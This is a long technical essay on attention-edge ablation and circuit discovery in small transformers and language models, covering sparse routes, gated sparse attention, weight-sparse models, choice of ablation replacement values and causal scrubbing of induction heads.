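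This example suits the skeleton view fairly well. The edge leads to the opening bracket, and the model needs only that bracket's type, so knowing where the model reads leaves little to find out about what it reads. The digit task has no single matching token, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that tasks which depend on one may favour this kind of result.

Even with brackets, the edge doesn't show how the model finds the right partner. Further interventions on the queries and keys indicated that the depth and distance directions help direct attention in the second layer. The model can do without those directions in the residual stream, but "unused" is too strong a word for them, because they seem to play some part in choosing the edge when they are present.

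### The sparse set of routes

The patching experiments cover only the D digit. The model could still combine N and B elsewhere in the prompt, such as at the last digit of B, and pass on a partial result from there. Darade and Thorat therefore worked backwards from the two output positions to search for a small set of routes sufficient for the whole task.

For every candidate route, they masked layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on, measuring accuracy on validation questions each time. A route counted as relevant if the first drop in accuracy was larger than 0.02, or two percentage points. They then extended the route upwards, counting each additional layer if masking it lowered accuracy by more than 20% of that first drop, and stopped after two layers in a row failed this test. If the first drop was ten points, for example, masking a further layer had to lower accuracy by more than two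 additional points.

On average, the search kept 28.33% of the candidate routes. With only these routes, accuracy averaged 93.40% and ranged from about 91% to 98% across seeds. Of the 18 routes that appeared in any of the three models, 17 appeared in all of them. The other route, which connects the tens digit of B to the first output position, was missing from only one model.

In the shared routes, the letter that marks each field connects to the digits of that field. The tens digit of B connects to its ones digit, where the model may combine the base into a single number. The digits of N, the ones digit of B and the D digit connect to both output positions, and the first output position connects to the second. No shared route joins one field to another before the output.

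The sparse edge set leaves out part of the mechanism. The full models get about one question in 600 wrong and the reduced ones about one in 15, so some of the routes the search discarded help. The search's rule makes this likely, since it can drop two routes that substitute for each other and ignores any route that matters for less than 2% of questions. Darade and Thorat don't claim that the set is minimal or unique.

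They also repeated the search with different thresholds to check how far the result depends on them. For all three models, they used first-drop thresholds of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 and later-drop thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. All 17 shared routes survived in 21 of these 27 searches. A route between fields appeared in only three searches, all for the same model at the loosest first-drop setting, and it ran from the letter that marks N to the letter that marks B. The separation between the fields therefore depends less on the thresholds than the exact list of routes does.

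### What the edges rule out

A good objection to this view is that the routes settled something important about the algorithm, more directly than the probes did. A position can only compute with tokens that reach it. In the reduced models, neither N nor B has a route to the D digit, so the D digit can't contain a quotient. No other prompt position can contain one either, because information from different fields is never combined there. The reduced models still answer 93.40% of questions, so they must answer nearly all of these without a staged computation in the prompt positions.

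This argument is about what is possible, and it doesn't require interpreting the vectors. It is also stronger than a failed probe, which may only mean that the quantity is stored in a form a linear regression can't find. But it applies only to the reduced model. The intact model could use a staged computation for some of the remaining questions, or run one in parallel as a backup. The patching results make that unlikely for the D digit, but the only evidence for the other positions in the prompt comes from the search.

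Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, applied the same reasoning to a much larger model. They gave Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer language model from Meta, sums such as 3 + 4 + 5. To test whether the model adds 3 and 4 at an early position and adds the 5 later, they replaced the state of each token after the first 15 layers with an average over many sums that had the same token in the same place. The average still reflects that the prompt is a sum, but not what the other numbers are. After that, they let only the last token read from the others, and only for two layers.

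With these restrictions, the model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums it could normally do. No earlier token could have held the sum of 3 and 4, because none had access to both. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic takes place at the last token, after the numbers arrive there separately. The same set of edges failed almost completely on simple word problems, so the conclusion doesn't apply to every prompt that calls for addition.

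In both studies, the edges rule out algorithms that combine the numbers before the output, and they narrow down where to look for the algorithm the model uses.

### The work left at the output positions

N, B and D reach the digit model's two output positions along separate routes, but how the model produces the answer from them there is still unknown. Darade and Thorat don't analyze this step, and they leave open whether it is orderly arithmetic. The model may compute the formula itself within the vectors at those two positions.

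Other procedures would use the same edges. For N = 700, B = 16 and D = 1, the formula divides 700 by 16 and rounds down to get 43, then divides 43 by 16 and takes the remainder, which is 11. A model could also start by removing everything above the requested digit. It would divide 700 by 256, keep the remainder of 188, then divide that by 16 and round down to get 11. Both procedures need the same digits at the same positions, but the intermediate value is 43 in the first and 188 in the second. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to find one of these numbers in the output vectors, change it and check whether the answer changed as predicted. The model may use neither procedure. With only 29,000 pairs of numbers and bases, it could rely on a collection of partial rules.

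The route from the first output position to the second is just as hard to interpret. To write the first 1 of the answer 11, the model must already have determined that the digit lies between 10 and 19, so much of the calculation has to happen at the first output position. The second position could receive the finished result from the first or repeat the calculation using its own routes to N, B and D. Either would explain why the search kept these routes.

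A long-running dispute about a simpler task shows how much room a fixed set of edges can leave. The task is modular addition, in which the model adds two numbers and starts again from zero at 59, as a clock does at 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers on it. Some had ordinary attention, and others always gave both numbers equal attention. In both kinds of model, each number a became a point on a circle at an angle wa, where w is a fixed step. Zhong and colleagues argued that the models with ordinary attention mostly add the two angles, which they called the Clock algorithm. The models with equal attention instead take the midpoint between the two points and work out the answer from the slice of the circle it falls in, which they called the Pizza algorithm. The two give slightly different scores to a candidate answer c:

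$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)\qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The additional factor in the Pizza score shrinks when the two points lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Zhong and colleagues tested for this factor by isolating single circles in a model with equal attention. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the model's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

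Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They grouped neurons that respond to the same circle and analysed each group as a whole, including groups from two of the models that Zhong and colleagues published. In both kinds of model, the inputs to these neurons formed the same filled disc, which fits adding the two points rather than their angles. They conclude that both kinds of model use the same algorithm and that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in training. The disagreement is entirely about what happens to the vectors after the model has read both numbers. Cutting edges would not help resolve it, since every proposed algorithm has to read the same two tokens.

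In larger models, much of the computation can happen after the last edge that matters. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, gave Llama-3-8B sums of two numbers with three-digit answers and switched off attention from a chosen layer upwards. Counting layers from 1, switching it off in layers 18 to 32 left accuracy at 99.9% or more, but starting at layer 17 reduced accuracy to about zero. Mamidanna and colleagues found the same boundary with three numbers. They also projected the last token's vector onto the vocabulary after each layer to see what the model would predict at that point, and the right answer emerged clearly only around layer 24. So for about seven layers, the model was still computing the answer but no longer needed to read from any other position.

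Yan studied these late layers by editing the last token's vector. For each value of a digit, he computed a direction, which was the average difference between vectors where the answer had that digit and vectors where it did not. Subtracting the direction for a tens digit of 2 and adding the one for 5 should change an answer of 423 to 453. This worked when the directions came from sums with the same hundreds digit. Directions from sums with a different hundreds digit mostly failed unless he rotated them by an amount estimated from the data. Random rotations did not help. So in these layers, where a minimal edge set would have no edges, the way the model stores one digit of the answer depends on the digit next to it.

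## The view that models should be trained to use few edges first

Some researchers think the difficulty starts in training. Ordinary training improves a model's predictions but doesn't penalise extra edges, so a model that could manage with three edges may spread the same work over thirty. A researcher who prunes such a model afterwards finds a tangled circuit because the model itself is tangled. Those who hold this view want to penalise edges during training and then read the circuit from the resulting model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, argue for this on the grounds that models are "not incentivised to employ simple algorithms during training".

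Ordinary training sometimes produces sparse solutions, but nothing in the training objective guarantees them. Only four of the twelve heads in each of Muşat's look-up models were useful, although their training did not limit the number. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) finds that as language models train, the causal effect of neurons at a sentence's subject tends to concentrate in fewer neurons, though by one measure the number rose again in one model at the end.

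### What pruning leaves of an ordinary model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured how well pruning works on a model trained in the ordinary way. The model, which they built at Anthropic, predicts English text and code and has one layer, four heads and 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote it as 331 million virtual weights, each connecting two units that a person might be able to name, such as an input token and an output token, or a token and a feature. A feature is a pattern in the feed-forward network's computation, which they extracted with a second network.

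Some of these weights are large but useless. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight. It arises because the model must fit a huge number of connections through a residual stream of only 256 numbers.

"Ablating Attention Weights to Find the Edges a Small Transformer Needs" ranked all the weights by their effect on the output and removed them from the bottom up. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights for a one-layer model. The paper also removed each of 7,765 randomly sampled weights alone and measured the change in loss. Of these, 47.6% helped the model on average. Supplying 90% of the total help would take about 2.4% of all the weights, or 8 million, and supplying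 99% would take 45 million.

These numbers support the premise that ordinary models are hard to prune down to something readable, but they don't transfer directly to attention edges. A virtual weight is a fixed link between two units, which can be tokens, positions or features, whereas an attention edge lets one position read from another in a particular head. The model Turner and colleagues studied also has to predict all kinds of text, so a small model with one task could need far fewer connections. They suspect that the density comes more from the units they chose than from the model itself, since the same computation can look dense in one set of units and sparse in another. Attention edges partly avoid this problem because the positions are already known.

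Removing weights from a trained model may not simplify its computation either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) studies a transformer that classifies images. In one test, the circuits for 20 image classes took up 19.8% of the original model's components and about one percentage point more in a version with 70% of its weights pruned.

### A gate on every edge

To train a model to use few edges, a researcher needs a way to count them. The softmax makes this awkward because it never gives a weight of exactly zero. A penalty on large weights would leave many small ones, and information could still flow through them. Draye and colleagues therefore give each edge a gate that is either open or closed:

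$$g_{ij}\sim\text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^{T}k_j)\big),\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j g_{ij}A_{ij}v_j$$

The logistic function σ turns the match score between a query and a key into a probability, and the gate opens at random with that probability. It opens 98% of the time for a score of 4 and 2% of the time for a score of −4. Because the gate acts after the softmax, closing it has the same effect as plain zeroing.

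All the gates in a row can close, and then the head adds nothing at that position. An ordinary head always has to attend to some token, and in GPT-2 much of that attention goes to the first token of the text. In the gated version of GPT-2, attention to that token is close to zero from layer 5 onwards.

Unlike learned masks on a frozen model, the gates depend on the input, so the model can use an edge for one sum and not for another. The model's weights also keep changing during training, so it can shift computation away from edges that the penalty is closing.

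The sum of the opening probabilities gives the expected number of open edges. For three edges with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, it is 1.5. Training minimises this sum over all layers while holding the prediction loss at or below a target τ:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j}\sigma(q_i^{T}k_j)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \text{loss}\le\tau$$

Training minimises the number of edges plus λ(loss − τ), where τ is the target loss chosen by the researcher, and adjusts λ automatically. λ grows when the loss is above the target, so that updates mostly improve predictions, and shrinks when the loss is below it, so that updates close more edges. The researcher therefore doesn't have to guess how strong the penalty should be. A random on-off choice has no gradient, so Draye and colleagues use a smooth approximation to pass gradients through it.

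### Two models that add two-digit numbers

Draye and colleagues illustrate the idea with two small transformers that add two-digit numbers. Both have four layers with one head per layer. One has ordinary attention, and the other has gates and a fixed penalty on open edges. They trained the two models separately, rather than adding the gates and penalty to the first model after training it.

Both models get the sums right in the examples shown. In the ordinary model, information about each token spreads over all the positions, and no procedure is apparent from its attention maps. The sparse model's attention pattern resembles the column addition taught in school. In the first layer, the position for each answer digit reads the two digits in its column. In the second layer, that position reads a carry from another position only if there is one. For 27 + 15, the tens digit would need the carry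 from 7 + 5. For 21 + 15, there is no carry, so the model would not use that edge.

A search that returns one edge set for the whole task would miss this, because it has to keep the carry edge for every sum if any of them needs it. Input-dependent gates show both where the edge leads and when the model uses it.

A drawing of the open edges leaves out some of the computation. If the carry edge opens only when there is a carry, then an open edge already gives part of the answer. The queries and keys must have detected the carry to open it, and the drawing doesn't explain how. Nor does it explain how the model adds 7 and 5 once information about both digits is at the same position.

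The comparison shows that a model of this size can add by a simple procedure when training favours it. The ordinary model may use the same procedure spread across more edges, or a different procedure, so the sparse model is not necessarily a simplified version of it.

### Closing more than 99% of the edges in a language model

For larger models, Draye and colleagues started from trained networks and continued training with gates. They set the target loss slightly above the original loss, and both models finished within 0.01 of it. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that the percentages refer to the edges a causal head can use.

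| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Tokens per training sequence | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Edges still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Open edges per head | About 5 | About 580 |

An average GPT-2 head has about five open edges for 64 positions, so most positions receive no information through it. A simpler method that keeps only each position's strongest edge would leave 64 edges per head. OLMo, which keeps roughly one edge per position in each head, largely retained its scores on a range of benchmarks.

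Having fewer open edges helps little if each task still needs most of them. Draye and colleagues ranked heads and edges by how much patching each one changed the model's preference for the right answer, then counted how many of the top-ranked ones they had to keep to recover 90% of that preference. On a prompt that requires copying a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed 9. Across all the tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

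GPT-2 had lost all but about one in 450 of its edges before the search began, so its circuits shrank much less than the model did. This makes the reduction in edges less impressive than it sounds. The reduction in heads is better evidence that the computation became more concentrated, because the penalty counts edges, not heads.

They also studied how features influence one another in GPT-2. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of a typical link between two features. For this analysis, they replaced the feed-forward networks with trained substitutes called cross-layer transcoders, which may not be reliable. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known circuit, that transcoders can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations and still match its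 behaviour.

The penalty also doesn't depend on how much information each edge carries. One edge in GPT-2 carries a vector of 64 numbers, so the model could close nine edges and send more information through the tenth. The graph of edges would be simpler, but the computation at each position would be harder to understand.

### Sparse weights and minimal architectures

Other researchers have made different parts of the model sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models with mostly zero weights on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

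For each of 20 small tasks, Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task with all the others fixed at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. When they instead ablated only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first feed-forward network detects an opening quotation mark, and a second distinguishes single from double. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as a key to find the mark and the second neuron's output as a value to copy its type.

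An edge in this circuit is a single nonzero weight between two components. It has no query or key position, because the model applies the same weights at every position. A model with very sparse weights can therefore use many attention edges. For example, Gao and colleagues draw a simplified version of another circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, with only four edges. One of its heads attends almost uniformly and averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. After 200 tokens, that head alone uses 200 attention edges into the last position.

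This circuit describes the sparse model well. An average becomes diluted as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did, even without pruning. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket in a comment above a simple list would make the model write two closing brackets, and it did.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, kept the whole architecture small, with no feed-forward networks and only one or two attention heads, which leaves little room for duplicates. The task imitates sentences such as "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to", which should continue with Mary. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a final marker where the model has to output the other name. With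 six names, there are 60 possible sequences.

A single head in one layer fails. It gives each of the two names a probability of about 50%. Two heads in one layer solve the task perfectly. The output of one head mostly points towards the sum of the two names, and the output of the other mostly points towards the correct name minus the incorrect one. When the model adds them, the incorrect name cancels:

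$$(\text{correct}+\text{incorrect})+(\text{correct}-\text{incorrect})=2\times\text{correct}$$

This architecture is minimal in the sense that one layer with a single head didn't work, but its attention uses more edges than the task requires. All three names affect the answer, so at least three edges must lead to the final marker, and three would be enough. One head could copy the first two names with a weight of one half each, while the other subtracts half of the repeated name. For John, Mary, Mary, this gives ½(John + Mary) − ½Mary = ½John. In Adhikari's trained model, the second head also attends to whichever of the first two names is the answer. Together, the two heads therefore put substantial weight on four edges for any one sequence, and on five across both arrangements. The attention maps alone can't show whether the trained model needs all of them.

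Adhikari also found that two layers with one head each can solve the task. In 2025 he described the second layer as using the first layer's output mainly through its queries and values, but in the abstract of the version published in 2026 he instead emphasised queries and keys. It can be hard to describe how two heads cooperate even when the model has no other heads.

He suggests that large models have more complicated circuits for this task because they must learn many tasks at once. That is plausible, but the task is also easier for his models, which don't have to identify which words are names or handle different sentence structures.

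### Whether the sparse model works like the original

The main objection to this approach is that retraining can change how a model reaches its answers. A circuit found in the sparse GPT-2 would then explain how the retrained model works, but not the original. A similar loss doesn't rule this out, because models with almost the same accuracy can differ a lot internally.

Draye and colleagues largely accept this. They say they never meant to preserve the original circuit, and that the penalty should be expected to reorganise the computation. When they compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2, 40% to 50% were the same. They also compared each sparse head's open edges with an equal number of the largest weights in the corresponding original head. The overlap was 5% to 10%, versus 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads.

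The overlap in heads depends on how many heads are compared. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 7% of their members, while two sets of sixty would share about 42%. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports this problem in a comparison of ordinary models with models whose weights were 75% sparse. Circuits from the smaller models overlapped more, but so did random circuits of the same size. The low overlap in edges is also hard to interpret, because large weights are not necessarily important and many of the largest in the original GPT-2 go to the first token, which the sparse model rarely attends to.

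The objection matters less to a researcher who is willing to use the sparse model in place of the original, because they need to understand only the sparse one. For OLMo, the replacement raises the loss by about 0.04. Switching to a model with sparse weights isn't practical, because Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

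Gao and colleagues therefore tried to link the two kinds of model by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its internal vectors into those of an existing ordinary model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results, which they call preliminary, are evidence that the two models represent some of the same things, but not that both use the same circuit. Training with the bridges also pushed the sparse model to resemble the ordinary one, which makes a match more likely.

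A circuit may not even describe the sparse model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small weight-sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits were usually smaller. One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he". In the full sparse model, a head attended strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked without the model's attention pattern because it kept only value components that respond to names, so the other tokens contributed almost nothing.

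In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits used the second name and failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time on those prompts. Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training.

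A closed edge gate contributes nothing in the model's normal operation, so the open edges on a given input include every edge the model used. Researchers therefore don't have to search for edges to leave out. This works best for a model with one task, such as the addition model. A general language model still has edges open for other purposes, so Draye and colleagues had to search for the ones that mattered to each task.

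Even a model trained to use few edges may use more than one circuit for a task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined some of OpenAI's published weight-sparse models and found that they used different circuits for differently worded versions of a task.

Small models allow better tests of the objection. For each sum, a researcher could restrict the ordinary model to the edges that the sparse addition model opens. If accuracy stayed high with those edges but fell with the same number of random edges of the same kind, that would show that the ordinary model can at least add using the sparse model's edges. If accuracy fell with the sparse model's edges, that would be evidence against the two models sharing a procedure, though the ordinary model might carry the same information along other edges.

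Another test would be to compare the models' errors on unusual inputs. The bracket circuit implies a specific failure on long lists, and Gao and colleagues confirmed it in the sparse model. If an ordinary model showed the same gradual failure, and an internal signal weakened as the list grew, that would be good evidence that both models count brackets by averaging. For GPT-2, the comparison also needs a copy given the same amount of extra training without the penalty on edges. If that copy differs from the original as much as the sparse model does, the extra training, rather than the penalty, could explain most of the change.

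## Does the result depend on what replaces the removed weight?

Cutting an edge removes information, but it also gives the later layers an input unlike any they had in training, which can lower accuracy on its own. The drop in accuracy by itself doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

In the 20-edge model, for example, position 4 has the layer 2 weights (0.02, 0.80, 0.12, 0.06) on A B C A, with 0.80 on the B that the model should output. On A B C B, the C at position 3 gets 0.98 and position 2 gets only 0.004. The table compares four replacements for the weight on position 2. Masking and the uniform row also change the other weights.

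| Replacement | Row on A B C A | Answer to A B C A | Answer to A B C B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.02, 0.80, 0.12, 0.06) | B | C | 100% |
| Zero | (0.02, 0, 0.12, 0.06) | C | C | 50% |
| Masking | (0.10, 0, 0.60, 0.30) | C | C | 50% |
| Uniform row | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | A | B | 0% |
| The weight's average over both sequences | (0.02, 0.40, 0.12, 0.06) | B | C | 100% |

Masking makes the surviving weights five times larger. That can't change the answer, because this model outputs the token with the most attention. If a feed-forward network processed the result, a C at five times its usual strength could itself cause errors.

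With the uniform row, the model answers A because A occurs twice in the sequence. Zeroing or masking this edge never produces that answer. A researcher who grouped the errors would see the model repeating the most frequent token and might mistake this for a behavior learned in training.

In the last row, the task needs L2(4,2) when the replacement is zero but not when it is the average. Zero is almost exactly the value this weight has on A B C B, so the model gives the answer for that sequence. The average removes the weight's dependence on the input, but the weight on position 3 still differs between the sequences (0.12 and 0.98), which is enough for the model to get both answers right.

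### Unfamiliar inputs and misleading ones

Zeroing and masking can both produce attention rows that the model would rarely or never compute itself, but even replacements made entirely of real values can be unusual for the model. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. If the vectors for some class fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point √2 × r from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge. They prove that the same thing eventually happens with almost any shape if a researcher patches enough pairs. They also tested three common kinds of intervention on trained models, and all three produced vectors outside the usual range.

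Some of these departures are harmless, because they lie in directions the later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues call others "pernicious", such as those that activate a pathway the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. An intervention can then produce the behaviour the researcher predicted, but for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues offer no general way to tell the two kinds apart. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes up the problem and notes that real networks come with no ground truth about which interventions succeed for the right reason.

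Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, consider unfamiliarity the wrong test because the neurons in a layer nearly determine one another, so changing any of them gives a combination that would almost never occur. The paper instead distinguishes deletion, the loss of information about the input, from spoofing, the insertion of false information. The false information either makes the model treat the input as a different one or conflicts with what the other components convey. An ordinary replacement value can cause the first kind of spoofing, as the zero does in the 20-edge model.

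### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson try to isolate deletion by choosing the replacement that does the least damage. For a component A, optimal ablation uses the constant

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big)$$

where $M(X)$ is the full model's output on input X and $M_A(X,a)$ is its output when A always has the value a. Gradient descent finds the constant, usually starting from the component's average.

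The reason to use $a^*$ is that no replacement that is independent of the current input does less damage. Such replacements include a zero, an average and a value from a randomly chosen other input. Let g(a) be the expected loss with a fixed value a, which is lowest at $a^*$. If a replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of g over several values, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. All these replacements delete the same information, so any damage beyond the minimum must come from spoofing. The minimum is therefore an upper bound on the damage from missing information, but it can be higher than that damage because sometimes every possible value causes some spoofing.

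Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the classifier should ideally give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes the value it would have for the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

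By the same calculation, replacing L2(4,2) with any constant from 0.13 to 0.96 keeps both answers correct. If we rescale each row to sum to one and treat it as output probabilities, a constant of about 0.45 gives the lowest average loss, 0.38, compared with 0.12 for the intact model. Replacing the weight with zero makes the loss infinite.

Li and Janson tested how much this matters in a trained model by replacing each attention head and feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small in turn, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They compared the resulting increases in loss with those from a counterfactual replacement, which takes the component's value from the same sentence with different names.

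| Replacement | Average increase in loss | Optimal increase as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random input | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, about eight-ninths of the damage from zeroing is spoofing. In the counterfactual row, the optimal increase is nearly as large as the counterfactual increase for the median component but only about an eighth as large on average, so a few components must account for most of the difference.

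The replacement also changed how well a circuit appeared to perform. With 1,000 of GPT-2's roughly 32,000 component edges kept, the best circuit under optimal constants had 62% lower loss than the best under averages, and 88% lower than the best under random inputs. Researchers had previously found a circuit for this task by hand. The best circuit of the same size improved on it by 29% with optimal constants, while circuits smaller than the manual one improved on it by about 85% with the other replacements. Li and Janson see this as favouring their method, since they think a circuit found by careful study probably contains the important parts.

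Optimal ablation is hard to combine with removing edges one at a time, because the best constants change with every set of edges. Li and Janson therefore train the constants together with a learned mask.

### When the constant does part of the work

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and the part that varies with the input. Zeroing the output removes both parts, but replacing it with its average removes only the varying part, a weakness that optimal constants share.

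In the 20-edge model, position 1 always holds A, so L1(2,1) always delivers the same thing. Replacing what it delivers with the average therefore changes nothing, and accuracy stays at 100%. Zeroing the edge lowers accuracy to 50%. The edge matters for understanding what the model computes, because the look-up fails without it, but it can be ignored when identifying which edges carry information about the current input.

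A search that can replace each removed weight with the best constant can get down to one edge, L2(4,3), with 100% accuracy, while the search with zeros ended with three edges. The first three tokens never change, so constants can replace all of layer 1. A constant of 0.45 can replace the weight on position 2. The model answers B when the weight of L2(4,3) is 0.12 and C when it is 0.98.

That one-edge model compares the weight on C with a fixed threshold, which is not how the intact model finds the answer. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal constants may activate mechanisms the model didn't use before. They think this is unlikely on a sufficiently complex task, because dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. This argument is less reassuring for the simple tasks people use for edge ablation.

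Another option is to train the model with zeros so that zero becomes a fair replacement. Li and Janson note that dropout, which zeroes random parts of a network during training, does this but also encourages the network to spread the same work over many parts. The gates that Draye and colleagues added to GPT-2 may be a better compromise, because that model was trained with zeroed edges and the penalty on open edges discourages duplication.

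### Causal scrubbing of induction heads

A 2022 experiment shows how an explanation can fail when the replacements come from other inputs. It used causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by resampling the supposedly unimportant parts, meaning that they are run on a different text. If the explanation is right, this should not hurt the model's performance.

The model had two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward networks. Two of its second-layer heads looked like induction heads, which perform the same look-up as the 20-edge model. For example, after "Mr. Dursley" and then "Mrs. Durs", they attend to the earlier "ley". The model's loss was 0.160 on tokens where such look-ups tend to help. Running the two heads on an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. The researchers then measured how much of this 0.053 increase they could undo by restoring only the inputs that were important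 according to a given explanation.

Their first explanation was the standard one, in which the queries and values come straight from the tokens and the keys come from a first-layer head that reads the previous token. Together these inputs restored only 35%. The table shows how they refined the explanation.

| What still runs on the real text | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
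| The standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads may contribute, with attention patterns from the other text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, but queries and keys may use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The previous-token head, and heads that attend to copies of the current token, run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For queries, the copy-attending heads read only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

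The second row is the most relevant to attention weights. Its first-layer patterns came from an unrelated text, yet 62% of the loss difference returned, so much of the effect doesn't depend on how those weights vary from text to text. The fourth row fits best but tells us little, because it leaves several heads untouched. The fifth fits five points worse but gives a more specific account. A head that attends to all earlier copies of "Democratic" collects much the same vector as one that attends only to the current "Democratic".

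The standard explanation may miss less of the mechanism than the 65% shortfall in the first row suggests, because some of that shortfall could be spoofing. A query built partly from another text may make the head search for the wrong token, which could be worse than having no query. The experiment didn't include zeros or constants for comparison.

A high score doesn't prove an explanation correct either. In a companion experiment on a small model that checks whether brackets balance, an explanation that left out one of the model's checks still scored 88%. Adding the check raised the score to 93%, but nobody could have known from the 88% alone that anything specific was missing.

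### Removing part of a weight

All of these methods remove an edge completely. Informal notes from 2026 describe partial removal in a small four-head model that outputs the largest of five numbers, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. Completely removing one head's attention from the answer position to the largest number lowered accuracy to 64%, and keeping about a tenth of the original score restored accuracy to 100%. A second head needed about 17% of its original score to reach 100%. Removing this attention in both heads lowered accuracy to 44%.

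"Ablating Attention Weights to Find the Edges a Small Transformer Needs" concludes that these heads don't work by attending to the largest number. It is just as possible that they do, but with more attention than they need. In the 20-edge model, L2(4,2) delivers the answer to A B C A, but B's weight only has to exceed C's, which is 0.12. Keeping 16% of B's original 0.80 leaves 0.128, and accuracy is 100% despite the tiny margin. These are working notes on a single model, so the exact percentages shouldn't be relied on heavily. The experiment is easy to repeat, though, and it separates two questions that full removal combines: whether the model needs the connection at all, and how strong it has to be.

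### Edges that matter because their weight is small

We can't learn anything about a weight that is already close to zero by zeroing it. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) found that such weights can still matter. They trained small transformers with one head per layer on a path-finding task. The input lists a directed graph's connections, a start and a goal, and the model has to output the next point on a path from the start to the goal.

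At some layers, a token attended strongly to every other token except one, and the identity of that one token carried the information. For example, a row of weights over five tokens might be (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.25). If the same five tokens are always present, their sum is fixed, so the head's output shows which one the head left out. Setting the third weight to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. Raising it to 0.25 and rescaling makes every weight 0.20, so the output no longer shows which token was left out.

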